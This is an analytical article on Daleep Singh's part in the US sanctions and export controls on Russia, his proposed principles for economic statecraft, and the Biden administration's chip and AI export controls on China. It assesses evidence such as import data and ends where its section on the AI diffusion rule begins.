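# Daleep Singh on export controls, economic statecraft and technology competition

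## Who is Daleep Singh, and how did the 2022 technology controls on Russia work?

Daleep Singh is an American economist who was President Joe Biden's deputy national security advisor for international economics from February 2021 to June 2022 and again from February 2024 to January 2025. In that role he worked on economic statecraft, the use of tools such as sanctions, export controls, tariffs, loans and investment to reach foreign-policy goals. He came to public notice in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and he explained the American economic response from the White House podium. The following month, the CBS News television report *Economic shock and awe* credited him with designing the sanctions. Since April 2025 he has worked at PGIM, the asset-management business of the insurer Prudential Financial.

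### Career and office

Singh studied economics at Duke University and took master's degrees in public administration and business at Harvard and MIT. He first worked as a management consultant, according to ThinkAdvisor's *PGIM Hires Economist Away From White House* (2022), and then went into finance. According to PGIM (2025), he spent eight years at Goldman Sachs, where he worked on US interest rates and emerging markets, and was at the Treasury from 2011 to 2017, where one of his posts covered Europe and Eurasia. While at the Treasury, he helped create the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014.

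After serving as chief economist of the investment firm SPX Capital, Singh ran the Markets Group of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The group implements monetary policy and carries out the Fed's lending of last resort, according to Indiaspora's profile *Daleep Singh*. During the pandemic, he led the launch of most of the Fed's emergency facilities. Between his two White House terms, he was chief economist of PGIM's bond business. He said he returned to the White House in 2024 with "a strong sense of unfinished business".

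Singh's White House office coordinated policy but did not write the rules. The Treasury writes and administers financial sanctions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. When a reporter asked Singh on 24 February 2022 how much Russian business the exemptions would spare, he referred the reporter to the Treasury. A year into the war, Wally Adeyemo, then the deputy Treasury secretary, likewise described the measures as something his department carried out with Commerce (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary of the Treasury Wally Adeyemo on International Sanctions*, 2023). Singh himself has credited Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, with leading the team. Journalists often call Singh the "architect" of the measures, a word that fits the choice and combination of measures better than their legal text.

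### Export controls and chokepoints

An export control is a rule that restricts sending certain goods, software or know-how to a particular country or company, or for a particular use, either by banning it or by requiring a licence. Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at Commerce from 2010 to 2017, explained how these rules differ from sanctions at a February 2023 hearing, whose transcript is the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls* (2024). Financial sanctions restrict money, for instance by freezing a bank's assets, while export controls apply to an item wherever it goes and whoever ends up using it. Singh often uses "sanctions" for both, so readers have to work out which measures he means when he describes what "sanctions" achieved.

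The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. For example, a factory in Malaysia that makes a chip on American machines needs an American licence to send it to Russia if the rule covers the chip, even though the chip never enters the United States.

Such a rule works only if the country imposing it holds a chokepoint, which is a product or service that others need and few can supply, so that the supplier can exert pressure by withholding it. Semiconductors looked like one. Russian plants made chips at 65 nanometres, about fifteen years behind the United States, Feldstein and Brauer (2024) estimate in *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank.

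### The design

At a White House briefing on 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion, Singh explained that financial sanctions would deny Russia foreign capital and export controls would deny it technology, and that only the United States and its partners could supply either. A year later, as a private citizen, he described how the planners had chosen pressure points. In *Statement by Daleep Singh*, his written testimony to the Senate, Singh (2023) said they had looked for areas where the allies could act at once and together, where they were collectively strong and Russia was weak, and where they made something Russia needed and could not easily replace.

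He named five channels that came out of this search:

- **Capital.** The allies cut off state banks holding about 80 percent of Russia's banking assets and immobilised about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves.
- **Technology.** They withheld advanced inputs from Russian industry and the Russian military.
- **Economic standing.** Russia lost its normal trading status with the G7 countries and its access to IMF and World Bank lending.
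- **Energy.** The allies set out to shrink Russia's role as a supplier over a period of years.
- **The elite.** Governments seized yachts, jets and apartments, mostly to show ordinary Russians how much Putin's circle had taken from them.

The technology controls began on 24 February 2022. At a White House briefing that day, Singh described sweeping restrictions on Russian military users and countrywide controls that denied Russia sensitive technology, mainly targeting its defence, aerospace and shipping sectors. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan coordinated their own controls with the United States. Singh said the combined controls would cut off "more than half of all high-tech imports going into Russia".

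Singh expected the financial measures to set off capital flight and inflation within weeks, and the export controls to slowly "atrophy" Russia's capacity to modernise the industries Putin wanted to build, such as aerospace, lasers and sensors. In his testimony he also gave the controls a more immediate aim, which was to deprive Russia's army in Ukraine of what it needed to keep fighting. The technologies he listed were semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum computing, robotics, biotechnology and hypersonics.

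The number of partners mattered because a buyer refused by one supplier can turn to another. The existing international export control groups, which date from the 1990s and concentrate on weapons, were of little help. Wolf told the senators that every member has a veto and that Russia belongs to three of the four groups. The allies therefore coordinated outside them. By May 2024, Singh counted 39 countries in the coalition.

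China was the obvious gap in the controls. On 18 February, a reporter asked Singh what the allies could withhold that Russia could not get from China. He answered that Russia had no way to replace Western inputs in the foundational technologies from anywhere, "including China".

Energy did not qualify as a pressure point. Russia was the world's second-largest producer of both crude oil and natural gas, by Singh's figures at the time, and oil and gas brought in two thirds of its export revenue, so Russia and its customers depended on each other. If the allies had blocked Russian oil, the price might have risen enough that Putin lost no revenue while drivers everywhere paid more. The first measures therefore exempted energy payments, although the technology controls aimed to reduce Russia's capacity to produce energy in the long run. Import bans and a cap on the price of Russian oil came later.

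Clay Lowery, a former Treasury official who testified beside Singh, said that the exempted oil and gas exports helped Russia's current account surplus nearly double in 2022, which brought in roughly an extra $100 billion.

### Why the measures came after the invasion

At a White House briefing on 22 February, just after Russia sent troops into the Donbas, Singh announced a first set of measures: a halt to the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, blocks on two state banks, limits on Russian government debt and sanctions on members of the elite. He kept the export controls in reserve. He said the purpose of sanctions was "to deter and prevent" a larger attack.

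Two days later, after the larger attack had begun, reporters asked why the administration had waited to impose sanctions. Singh said early sanctions would have let Putin claim that the West had never been serious about diplomacy. He argued that they would also have been a sunk cost, so Putin might as well take what he had already paid for, "which is Ukraine's freedom". In 2024 Singh added that sanctions before the invasion would have split the allies.

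The sunk-cost argument is partly right, because a penalty deters only while the target can still avoid it. But that is a reason not to impose the whole package early, and it doesn't rule out imposing part of it, as the administration did on 22 February. The argument also assumes that Putin was weighing the penalty. By May 2024 Singh thought Putin had probably been on a "preset course" to invade and cared far more about the battlefield than about the economy. If that is right, the threat had little chance of working, and the months of warning gave Russia time to prepare.

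### What happened to the economy

Singh's early forecasts greatly overstated the damage to Russia's economy. In March 2022 he told CBS that the best projections had the economy shrinking to half its size. In April, in NPR's *A look at whether the sanctions on Russia are actually working* (2022), he cited a projected fall of more than ten percent that would wipe out fifteen years of gains. The economy contracted by 2.5 percent that year, according to a Russian central bank figure in his testimony. He conceded there that the damage was "smaller than what I expected".

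Singh called Russia's apparent resilience a Potemkin façade. He argued that capital controls had saved the ruble but isolated the country, high energy prices had brought in money but driven customers away, and a rise of almost 60 percent in government spending had drained the country's savings. These are reasons to expect weaker growth later, but they do not make the forecast correct. Lowery, who was more sceptical about the first year, agreed that a slow decline was likely. Part of the error may come from Singh's reliance before the invasion on the precedent of 2014, when a milder package preceded a collapse of the ruble and a recession. Oil prices also collapsed in 2014, whereas they rose in 2022.

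### What happened to the imports

The best test of the technology controls is *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, a Kyiv School of Economics paper by Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024). It uses records of individual import transactions into Russia from January 2021 to October 2023 to track two groups of goods. "Battlefield goods" are 45 customs categories, including chips and communications equipment, that the allies had marked as priorities. "Critical components" cover a wider range of goods, in 485 narrower categories that the researchers chose.

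| Period | Battlefield goods, monthly average | Critical components, monthly average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | $3.21 billion |
| March to July 2022 | $0.57 billion (down 45.5%) | $1.69 billion (down 47.4%) |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion (no change) | $2.41 billion (down 25%) |
| January to October 2023 | $0.93 billion (down 10.0%) | $2.29 billion (down 28.8%) |

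Neither basket matches what Singh meant by "high-tech imports", but both are close enough to test his claim. His figure of "more than half" was nearly right for about five months, but after that it was wrong, and badly wrong for the battlefield goods.

His February 2023 claim is less well supported. He told the Senate that Russia's imports had fallen by "well over half" since the invasion, and imports of restricted high-tech goods by even more. His footnote for this cites a single newspaper article from June 2022, when imports were near their lowest. Purchases of battlefield goods had returned to their old level months before he testified. In fairness, Russia had stopped publishing trade statistics, and the Kyiv study did not appear until January 2024.

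Heavy buying before the war and higher prices after it complicate the comparison in opposite ways. Russia bought $1.59 billion of battlefield goods a month in the last quarter of 2021, an unusually high figure that the researchers attribute to stockpiling ahead of the controls. Without that quarter, the pre-war average drops to about $0.89 billion, slightly less than Russia spent per month in 2023. But the figures are in dollars, and smugglers charge more. Singh said in 2024 that countries still selling restricted goods to Russia were charging a premium of perhaps over 60 percent. If that markup applied to all the goods counted, the quantity Russia bought in 2023 would have been over 40 percent below the full pre-war average. The true change probably lies between these two estimates, and the controls probably made the goods much more expensive rather than cutting off the supply.

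Bilousova and colleagues also traced the goods through the supply chain. In the first ten months of 2023, companies headquartered in coalition countries produced 43.9 percent of the battlefield goods by value. Factories in those countries made 20.9 percent, sellers there made 9.7 percent of the final sales, and only 4.8 percent was shipped to Russia from a coalition country. Mainland China shipped 53.2 percent and Hong Kong 22.7 percent, while Turkey and the United Arab Emirates shipped much less. Not all of these sales were illegal, because the controls have exemptions.

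Singh was half right about China. Of 2,797 foreign parts that Ukrainian investigators had documented in Russian weapons, 95 percent came from coalition companies and 4 percent from Chinese ones. Chinese firms had not replaced Western chip designers inside the missiles, though companies such as Huawei and Lenovo supplied a large share of the wider trade. Singh's answer left out that Chinese and Hong Kong traders could pass the Western parts on to Russia.

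Feldstein and Brauer explain that those parts were so hard to stop because many are ordinary and middlemen are plentiful. The generator of Russia's Orlan-10 drone runs on a Texas Instruments chip common in heating and air-conditioning systems, and where Russian engineers cannot get heat-resistant military chips, they add heat sinks and insulation to civilian ones. The Emirates exported fifteen times as many chips to Russia in 2022 as the year before. Singh had spoken mostly of frontier technologies, such as quantum computing and artificial intelligence, but the army's most pressing need was for parts that thousands of distributors keep in stock, too many to make an effective chokepoint.

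The two studies draw different conclusions. The Kyiv researchers think the controls could still do great harm to Russian arms production, because the weapons still depend on coalition companies, and that enforcement is the weak point. The Carnegie researchers think the leaks come from lasting features of world trade and that better enforcement by BIS would not close them. Ukrainian government estimates in the Kyiv study show Russian missile production rising from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 at the end of 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the "crippling effects" Singh described to the Senate.

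### Singh's answer in 2024

Back in office, Singh discussed evasion in a speech on 28 May 2024 that opened the Brookings Institution's *Sanctions on Russian* (2024). He compared sanctions to antibiotics, saying that repeated use builds resistance. He now said Russia's imports of key components had fallen by roughly a third, even though its defence spending had nearly tripled. That drop is much smaller than his 2023 claim and close to the Kyiv figure for critical components. He also said that 90 percent of the chips and microelectronics Russia imported in 2023 had gone through China, and that nearly 40 percent of the older-generation chips China supplied were defective.

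Singh also cited a fall of almost three quarters in Russia's imports from coalition countries, and of almost 95 percent for items critical to weapons. These figures cover only direct shipments and leave out goods rerouted through other countries, so they don't show how far Russia's total supply fell.

Singh acknowledged that the share of Russian weapons with American or allied components was "alarmingly and unacceptably high", and that the budget of the unit that runs export controls had stayed flat since the war began while its list of controlled items grew by thousands. Feldstein and Brauer had found that the unit's analysts relied mainly on Google searches and Excel spreadsheets.

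His remedy was for goods companies to behave more like banks and know their customers, their customers' customers and the final users. Bloomberg News' *Too Many US Goods Still Getting to Russia, US Official Says* (2024), a report on the speech, pointed out that banks built large departments for such checks over two decades of American sanctions, while most manufacturers lack them. Singh said the financial system's checks took decades to build after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that technology and goods companies now had to do the same "at warp speed". He thought the need went beyond Russia. Most of America's strategic adversaries run current account surpluses, meaning broadly that they earn more abroad than they spend there. They can manage without foreign lenders, so pressure on them has to go through goods and technology.

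The comparison with banks is useful, but it makes the task look easier than it is. A bank sees every payment it processes, whereas a chip can be resold several times after the first sale without the manufacturer knowing. Bilousova and colleagues therefore want checks to start with the sale to the first distributor, and they doubt that companies will make the effort unless governments investigate and impose meaningful fines. Singh's speech emphasized manufacturers' responsibility more than penalties for them, though he said the administration was considering wider controls on American-branded goods, including those made abroad.

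Singh gave one piece of evidence that pressure on intermediaries could work. He said trade between China and Russia had dropped since December 2023, when Biden widened the Treasury's power to punish foreign banks that finance Russia's war effort. The Kyiv data end two months before that measure. The measure was also a financial sanction, which used checks that banks already had.

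## When does he think a country should use sanctions and export controls?

Singh gave his fullest answer in a speech to a Washington think tank on 16 January 2025, four days before he left office. The Atlantic Council published the transcript as *Daleep Singh outlines five principles*. He proposed five principles to limit the use of restrictive tools, meaning sanctions, export controls, tariffs and other measures that cause a target economic pain. The United States would adopt the principles first, followed by its allies, then non-aligned countries and eventually its adversaries.

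### Why he wants limits

According to figures Singh cited, the number of people and organisations under sanctions worldwide had grown about tenfold since 2000, and trade restrictions had tripled in five years. He expected the growth to continue, for three reasons. Rivals with nuclear weapons avoid fighting each other directly, so they compete through economics, energy and technology. World trade is still close to its peak as a share of output, so governments have many trade ties they could restrict. And after the pandemic and a run of financial and energy crises, governments no longer assume the cheapest supply chain is safe.

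One danger he saw in overusing sanctions and export controls is that countries that find American measures arbitrary will look for alternatives to the dollar and to American technology. China has been building payment systems outside the reach of US sanctions, including mBridge, a platform for settling payments in central banks' digital currencies. Singh said the sums involved were too small to matter to the world economy, but large enough to cover a significant part of Russia's purchases of military-related goods from China.

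Researchers at the same event presented figures that make this danger look distant. The dollar's share of the world's foreign reserves had slipped from 59 to 57 percent in a year, no single rival had gained the difference, and 88 percent of foreign exchange transactions still involved dollars. In a 2026 podcast, Columbia Energy Exchange's *Daleep Singh on the Need for a US Industrial Policy Playbook*, Singh replied that the warning sign is the construction of the alternative systems, not such figures. He may be right, but if so, nobody can measure how much any single sanction weakens the dollar, and officials who want to impose one can easily ignore the harm.

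There is stronger evidence for the other danger, retaliation. China accounts for almost a third of world manufacturing and dominates the supply of many goods, such as batteries, port cranes and drug ingredients. Russia restricted its exports of enriched uranium in November 2024, and China answered American tariffs in 2025 with controls on key minerals. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman likewise argue in *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, that the United States now faces powers with chokepoints of their own.

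### The five principles

Singh restated the principles a few months later, with historical cases, in his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Right Way to Wield America's Economic Power* (2025).

The first is to use sanctions sparingly and for a clear, achievable objective. Before imposing a measure, officials should write down its purpose, how they expect it to change the target's choices, what diplomatic or military steps will accompany it and whether it needs allies. They should then review it periodically. Regime change is usually not an achievable objective, because an autocrat who gives up power risks jail or worse, and relief from sanctions can't make up for that. Singh's example is the American "maximum pressure" campaign against Venezuela, which he blames for economic collapse and mass migration without political change. Targets also need to know which behaviour would end the penalty. Jack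 Lew, President Obama's second Treasury secretary, said in the *Irregular Warfare Podcast* episode *Chokepoints* (2026) that if a government never lifts its sanctions, no target has a reason to comply.

The second principle is to match the force of a measure to its expected effect, uncertainties and spillovers (harm to anyone other than the target). Officials have to estimate how many countries will join, whether the target can make the missing goods or buy them elsewhere, and how well their own economy would withstand retaliation. The essay also rules out targeting food, medicine or humanitarian goods, and seizing private property without due process. Singh cites the UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s as a warning because it caused great suffering and gave the regime material for propaganda.

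Third, officials should judge in advance whether the pain will change the decisions of the target country's leaders. The economists who design sanctions know how to damage a banking system, but they may not know whether the ruler will care, so Singh wants their analysis combined with political intelligence. He admits that governments often don't know exactly how much pain would be enough, or whether any amount would be.

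The fourth principle is coordination, both with allies and with the companies, regulators and central banks that carry out the measures. More partners mean a bigger impact, fewer ways to evade the measures and more legitimacy. Singh's example of failed coordination is the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, which European allies opposed. Coordination can also mean asking partners for less, as in Lew's account of the earlier Iran sanctions. The United States let China and India reduce their purchases of Iranian oil gradually. Lew thinks that demanding an end to the purchases would have lost their cooperation and led to cheating.

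Last, measures should be easy to tighten or loosen. In 2018 American sanctions on the Russian aluminium producer Rusal disrupted world markets. The Treasury delayed enforcement, then lifted the sanctions once the company changed its ownership.

Singh had given two earlier lists, one on the day of the invasion in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022) and one a year later in his Senate testimony.

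| 24 February 2022 | 28 February 2023 | 16 January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impactful: show resolve and the capacity to impose overwhelming costs | Sparing: only when core international principles are at stake | Sparing: for a clear and achievable objective |
| Responsible: spare ordinary Russians and limit spillovers | Responsible: avoid unnecessary spillovers | Calibrated to impact, spillovers and uncertainty |
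| – | – | Likely to affect the target's decisions |
| Coordinated | Coordinated | Coordinated |
| Flexible | Flexible | Flexible |
| Sustainable: the effect takes time | Sustainable: the effect compounds over time | – |

The new principle fills a gap that the war had exposed, because the 2022 list covered whether sanctions would hurt Russia but not whether the harm would change Putin's mind. Singh gave no reason for dropping "sustainable". The omission is a loss, because a slow-acting measure works only if later governments keep it. *When Economic Security Meets Economic Statecraft* (Lyngaas, Shatz and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, includes sustainability among its four principles. The first item also became looser between 2023 and 2025, since a "geopolitical objective" can include keeping a technological lead over a rival that has broken no international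 rule.

### A separate test for technology controls

Singh's third principle, about the target's decisions, suits sanctions better than some export controls. Edward Fishman, a former sanctions official who wrote a book on chokepoints, said on the same podcast as Lew that certain American controls on China are meant to weaken its technology, whatever Beijing decides. Singh's first principle allows for such controls, since he counts degrading a target's capabilities as a legitimate objective, but the third gives officials little help in judging them.

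He described a more suitable test on Columbia Energy Exchange. Officials would first identify the technologies that are foundational for growth or security, and keep the list up to date with advice from industry. Second, they would note which of these their country leads in, or expects to, and which its rivals lead in. Third, they would ask whether the target could make a substitute or buy one from a third country, and whether enough other suppliers would join the controls to stop foreign competitors from taking the lost sales. Finally, they would simulate many rounds of control and counter-control to see whether their own country ends up better off. If the expected benefit is too small, they should not impose the controls. The controls on ordinary chips for Russia would have struggled at the third step, because traders in China and Hong Kong could supply the same parts.

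### Russian oil as an example

Singh used Russian oil to show how the principles work when conditions change. Early in the war, when energy supplies were tight, the United States stopped importing Russian oil within weeks and released 180 million barrels from its strategic reserve, but it did not try to stop Russia from selling to others. Officials still feared a price shock, which was why they had left energy out of the first sanctions, and Singh said poor countries would have suffered most from one.

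Their compromise was the price cap of late 2022. Companies in the G7 countries supplied about 90 percent of the shipping, insurance and trade finance for oil, according to Singh's testimony. The allies let them serve Russian cargoes only if the buyer paid no more than a set price, initially $60 a barrel. They wanted to keep the oil flowing while reducing what Russia earned from it.

In January 2025 the administration targeted the exports directly. It sanctioned two of Russia's four largest oil producers, 183 vessels, and dozens of traders and oil-service companies, and it ended the exemption for energy payments. Singh said conditions had changed: forecasters expected supply to exceed demand comfortably over the next year, other producers had spare capacity, and American inflation had fallen by two thirds from its peak. He said the objective had always been to impose the highest cost on Putin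 that the allies could bear.

This case illustrates calibration and flexibility well, but the third principle less well, because Singh gave no estimate of how much lost revenue would change Putin's decisions. The timing also left enforcement almost entirely to the next administration.

A year later, he told Columbia Energy Exchange that he wished the administration had imposed secondary sanctions on Russian energy, which would have cut foreign buyers off from the American financial system. He said he had lacked support inside the government, and that energy sales had more than replaced the reserves the allies froze. This is hard to reconcile with his account in the speech. Either he wanted secondary sanctions early in the war and was willing to risk the price shock he gave as the reason for restraint, or he wanted them later and the administration waited longer than market conditions required.

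Singh also said in the speech that all five principles had guided the administration's Russia sanctions, export controls and China tariffs, often in ways the public never saw. Outsiders can't check much of that. In the same weeks as the oil measures, the administration had announced sanctions on Venezuelan officials, on parties to Sudan's civil war and on an aide to Hungary's prime minister. Singh conceded that reasonable people could debate whether these would have enough effect to justify them. His essay goes further and criticises Biden's decision that January to block a Japanese company's purchase of US Steel, as an example of leaders using economic tools for immediate political gain.

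### What he would change in government

Responsibility for these tools is spread across the Treasury, Commerce, the State Department and the US Trade Representative. In the speech, Singh suggested following Japan, which raised economic security to cabinet level in 2021. By July 2025, he was calling for a full department in a Marketplace radio interview, *The case for a U.S. Department of Economic Security*, and agreed that building it would take decades. He had considered expanding the Treasury instead, but thought no existing agency had the authority or range of expertise. The department would also handle positive tools, such as loans and investment, which offer other countries a benefit.

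Singh's model for better analysis is the Federal Reserve, which regularly reviews its tools and tests them against hypothetical crises. He wants officials to simulate economic conflicts in which every side adapts over several years, and to work with ranges of outcomes because he thinks single forecasts are close to useless. His own failed forecast of a Russian collapse in 2022 supports this view. He expected a simulation of a conflict with China, whose banking sector is thirty times the size of Russia's, to show that there was no "knockout blow" Western democracies could afford. He praised the economists already doing this work at the State Department and the Treasury, but said the Treasury's sanctions office still used computer systems from the 1970s. War on the Rocks' *Operationalizing a Doctrine for U.S. Economic Statecraft*, which discusses an earlier version of his ideas, agrees that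 the agencies lack the money, staff and organisation to carry them out.

Singh's most ambitious proposal is an international agreement on restrictive economic measures, in the spirit of the Geneva Conventions. The idea came from his travels after Russia invaded Ukraine, when two thirds of the world's population lived in countries that had not joined the sanctions on Russia. Officials in countries such as India, Indonesia and Turkey told him that sanctions would not sway Putin and looked like American brute force. Singh would start small, as the original conventions did in the 1860s with a rule protecting medical staff, and would negotiate with allies before approaching rivals.

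Millar and Tilahun (2026) also think the idea needs development. The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm, but Millar and Tilahun find the equivalent rules for economic coercion badly underdeveloped. They worry mainly about the harm sanctions do to people in the target country. Singh shares this concern, but he argues mostly from American self-interest. He says the United States gains most from the present economic order, so it has most to lose if that order breaks up.

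### Would anyone keep to the rules?

Lew warned against the overuse of sanctions in 2016, while he was Treasury secretary, and their use kept growing. When the moderator of the Atlantic Council event asked why, Singh offered four possible reasons:

- Sanctions fill the space between going to war and merely expressing disapproval.
- Leaders get the political benefit at once, while the worst costs come years later.
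- A president can impose sanctions by executive order, but loans, investment and debt relief need money from Congress.
- A power that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage, which Singh compared to bringing "a plastic knife to a gunfight".

An international agreement would help only with the last of these. The others would tempt a president even if every rival behaved well, and Singh's domestic reforms might add to that temptation. He told the same audience that the use of sanctions had grown partly because governments had become better at producing them. A large new department would make sanctions even easier to produce, unless it also had the power to reject them.

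Kai Ryssdal, the Marketplace host, objected that the plan assumes a government that deliberates carefully, which he did not see in Washington in 2025. Singh said he was trying not to sound naive and only wanted to start a conversation. He also said that no president would accept "handcuffs", but that a doctrine would improve discipline and legitimacy. This was a retreat from his Senate testimony, in which he said that one of a doctrine's two purposes was to constrain the United States. A written doctrine could still make a president explain a departure from it, but it could not prevent one. Singh described a discouraging precedent at an Atlantic Council forum in September 2024. Britain spent sixteen years writing a handbook of economic warfare and abandoned it in 1960 because officials thought nuclear weapons had made the subject irrelevant, although Singh thinks they have made it more important.

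The Hinrich Foundation's *A new war fought with old arms* (2024) argues that American financial warfare has not curbed conflict, and that poorly targeted measures can raise tensions without addressing the causes of conflict. Singh defends the sanctions over Ukraine by comparing them with the alternatives he saw in 2022, which were fighting a nuclear power or letting the invasion go unanswered. His comparison leaves out military aid, which the allies also gave Ukraine, and it supports using sanctions in a crisis better than it supports using them routinely.

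Many American specialists accept the tools and want better rules for them. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026), Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026) calls for disciplined use of chokepoints and close work with allies, and warns that overuse could erode American power. Kilcrease's *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026) proposes an American doctrine of economic pressure. Both doctrines are for one country, however, and would not include China or Russia.

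Singh expects both to be reluctant at first. He argues in his essay that an agreement among democracies would still be worth having, because it would align their conduct, set norms and build pressure on countries that abuse economic tools. But his gunfight comparison also applies to a coalition, since members that kept the rules would be holding back against rivals that broke them. The problem is smallest for a ban on blocking food and medicine, because members would give up little leverage even if others broke it. Limits on chips, minerals or payment systems would be much harder to agree on, because each power would have to give up its most effective tools.

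## What did he say and do about China, chips and AI while in office?

The Biden administration issued its first broad controls on selling advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022 and tightened them on 17 October 2023. Singh was out of government on both dates, between his two White House terms. Two later measures came during his second term. The controls of 2 December 2024 covered memory chips and chipmaking tools, and the AI diffusion rule of 13 January 2025, since withdrawn, limited sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world.

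### Who made the chip policy

The 2022 controls stopped China from buying leading AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia then designed modified chips for Chinese customers, and the 2023 update banned those too.

The technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC) drove these controls, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), a history of Biden's China policy that draws on interviews with 33 former officials. It names Tarun Chhabra, who ran that staff, his colleague Chris McGuire, and Jason Matheny, who oversaw technology policy across the White House. Chhabra and Matheny came from a Georgetown University think tank that had proposed such controls before Biden took office. The Wire China, a news magazine that spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, also describes Chhabra as a key architect of the controls and says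 Jake Sullivan backed him. Neither account of the chip controls mentions Singh.

His first term overlapped with the preparations. The technology staff settled on its approach by the summer of 2021, and Biden approved the controls by early 2022. The NSC's international economics team helped Chhabra and McGuire find the chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment history. Singh was the senior White House official for international economics, so he may well have contributed. But neither account records what he did, or which side he took when the agencies disagreed. The Pentagon and the NSC wanted strict controls, while the Treasury's leaders thought it better to keep China dependent on American technology. Singh is not among the many former officials thanked in the history, so its omission of him is only weak evidence that he played no part.

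The China plan also shaped the measures against Russia for which Singh is best known. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. He meant the foreign direct product rule, which the administration applied to Russia two months after the party.

### The December 2024 controls

An AI chip constantly fetches data from memory, and with ordinary memory its processor spends much of the time waiting. High-bandwidth memory delivers data fast enough to keep the processor busy. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an industry estimate that this memory makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Under the earlier controls, Huawei could still buy it abroad, mostly from Samsung,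 for its own AI chips.

Under the new controls, selling advanced high-bandwidth memory to anyone in China, or to a Chinese-owned company elsewhere, required a licence that officials would normally refuse. The limit was 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of memory, which ruled out almost everything newer than a type introduced in 2016. Micron in the United States and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea dominate the market. Because the Korean companies use American equipment, the foreign direct product rule covered their sales too.

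China could still try to make the memory itself, so the administration also restricted more chipmaking tools. It extended the foreign direct product rule to certain foreign-made tools if they contained even one chip produced with American equipment, as nearly every modern tool does. The rule exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not those from South Korea, which had none. The Commerce Department also added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, to the list of those that need a licence to buy controlled goods.

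CSIS found that the controls had a sensible aim but came late. Reuters reported in July 2024 that they were coming, and Chinese companies were stockpiling memory by early August. The administration also left off the list CXMT, China's strongest maker of the type of chip used to build high-bandwidth memory. Still, earlier controls had held back SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC had hoped to process hundreds of thousands of advanced wafers a month but was stuck in the low tens of thousands.

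State, Defense, Commerce, Energy, the intelligence agencies and the White House debated the package. Singh may have taken part, but CSIS does not name him. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, defended the package in public.

### The AI diffusion rule

The 2023 update had required licences for AI chips going to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, because officials feared that Chinese companies would obtain or rent computing power there. Each case took a long negotiation. The Emirati company G42 negotiated for months and had to sell its stakes in Chinese firms and remove its Huawei equipment before it could get Nvidia chips. The diffusion rule replaced much of this bargaining with standard terms, as Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains. The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

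| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Essentially unlimited |
| Two | About 120 countries, including India, Israel, Mexico, Singapore and Switzerland | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with Washington |
| Three | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Effectively none |

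A White House fact sheet set out large exceptions to the caps. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. A company from a tier-two country could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met American security standards. Trusted companies from the United States and tier-one countries, such as the big cloud providers, could place up to 7 percent of their computing power in any one tier-two country.

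The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI system has learned. The restriction applied only to closed models above a threshold that no model had reached at the time. Developers could still publish open models freely.

Singh does not appear in four sources on the rule that name other officials. Sullivan presented it to reporters, according to FDD (2025), and Raimondo defended it in a press release that GZERO Media (2025) quotes. In December 2024, an industry coalition objected to the coming rule in a letter to Sullivan and the White House chief of staff (SIIA, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework*, 2024). Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official, has spoken about working on the rule.

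### What he said about AI

Two months after his return, in a speech at CSIS's *2024 Global Development Forum* (2024), Singh said that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology were foundations of both economic growth and military power. He pointed to China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology, and said the risks of letting technology spread freely for commercial purposes had become clear. In his Atlantic Council speech of January 2025, he added advanced chips to the list. He said each of these technologies could "reorder the league tables of military preeminence", so he was not surprised that governments were imposing more controls.

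In the same answer he made his one known comment on extinction risk. He borrowed the word "apocaloptimists" from Matheny, explaining that it describes people with very high hopes for technology, provided it does not wipe out humanity. He said many policymakers thought the word about right. The remark was closer to a joke than an argument, and Singh did not explain how AI might cause extinction, how likely he thought it was, or whether export controls would help. He has said little else about AI safety. The White House made a safety argument for the diffusion rule, citing the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks, but Singh's own case for controls was about military advantage.

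Military advantage can justify controls of very different strength. In September 2022 Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China in chips was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Singh did not say how large the lead should be in his main speeches of the second term. But three days after the diffusion rule came out, he said that American technology restrictions remained "narrow and targeted". He added that the administration's "small yard, high fence" approach, strict controls on a short list of sensitive technologies, followed the principles he was proposing.

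### Does the diffusion rule fit his principles?

Singh did not mention the diffusion rule in that speech, so the following test is an outside judgement. It uses two of his five principles, coordination and calibration.

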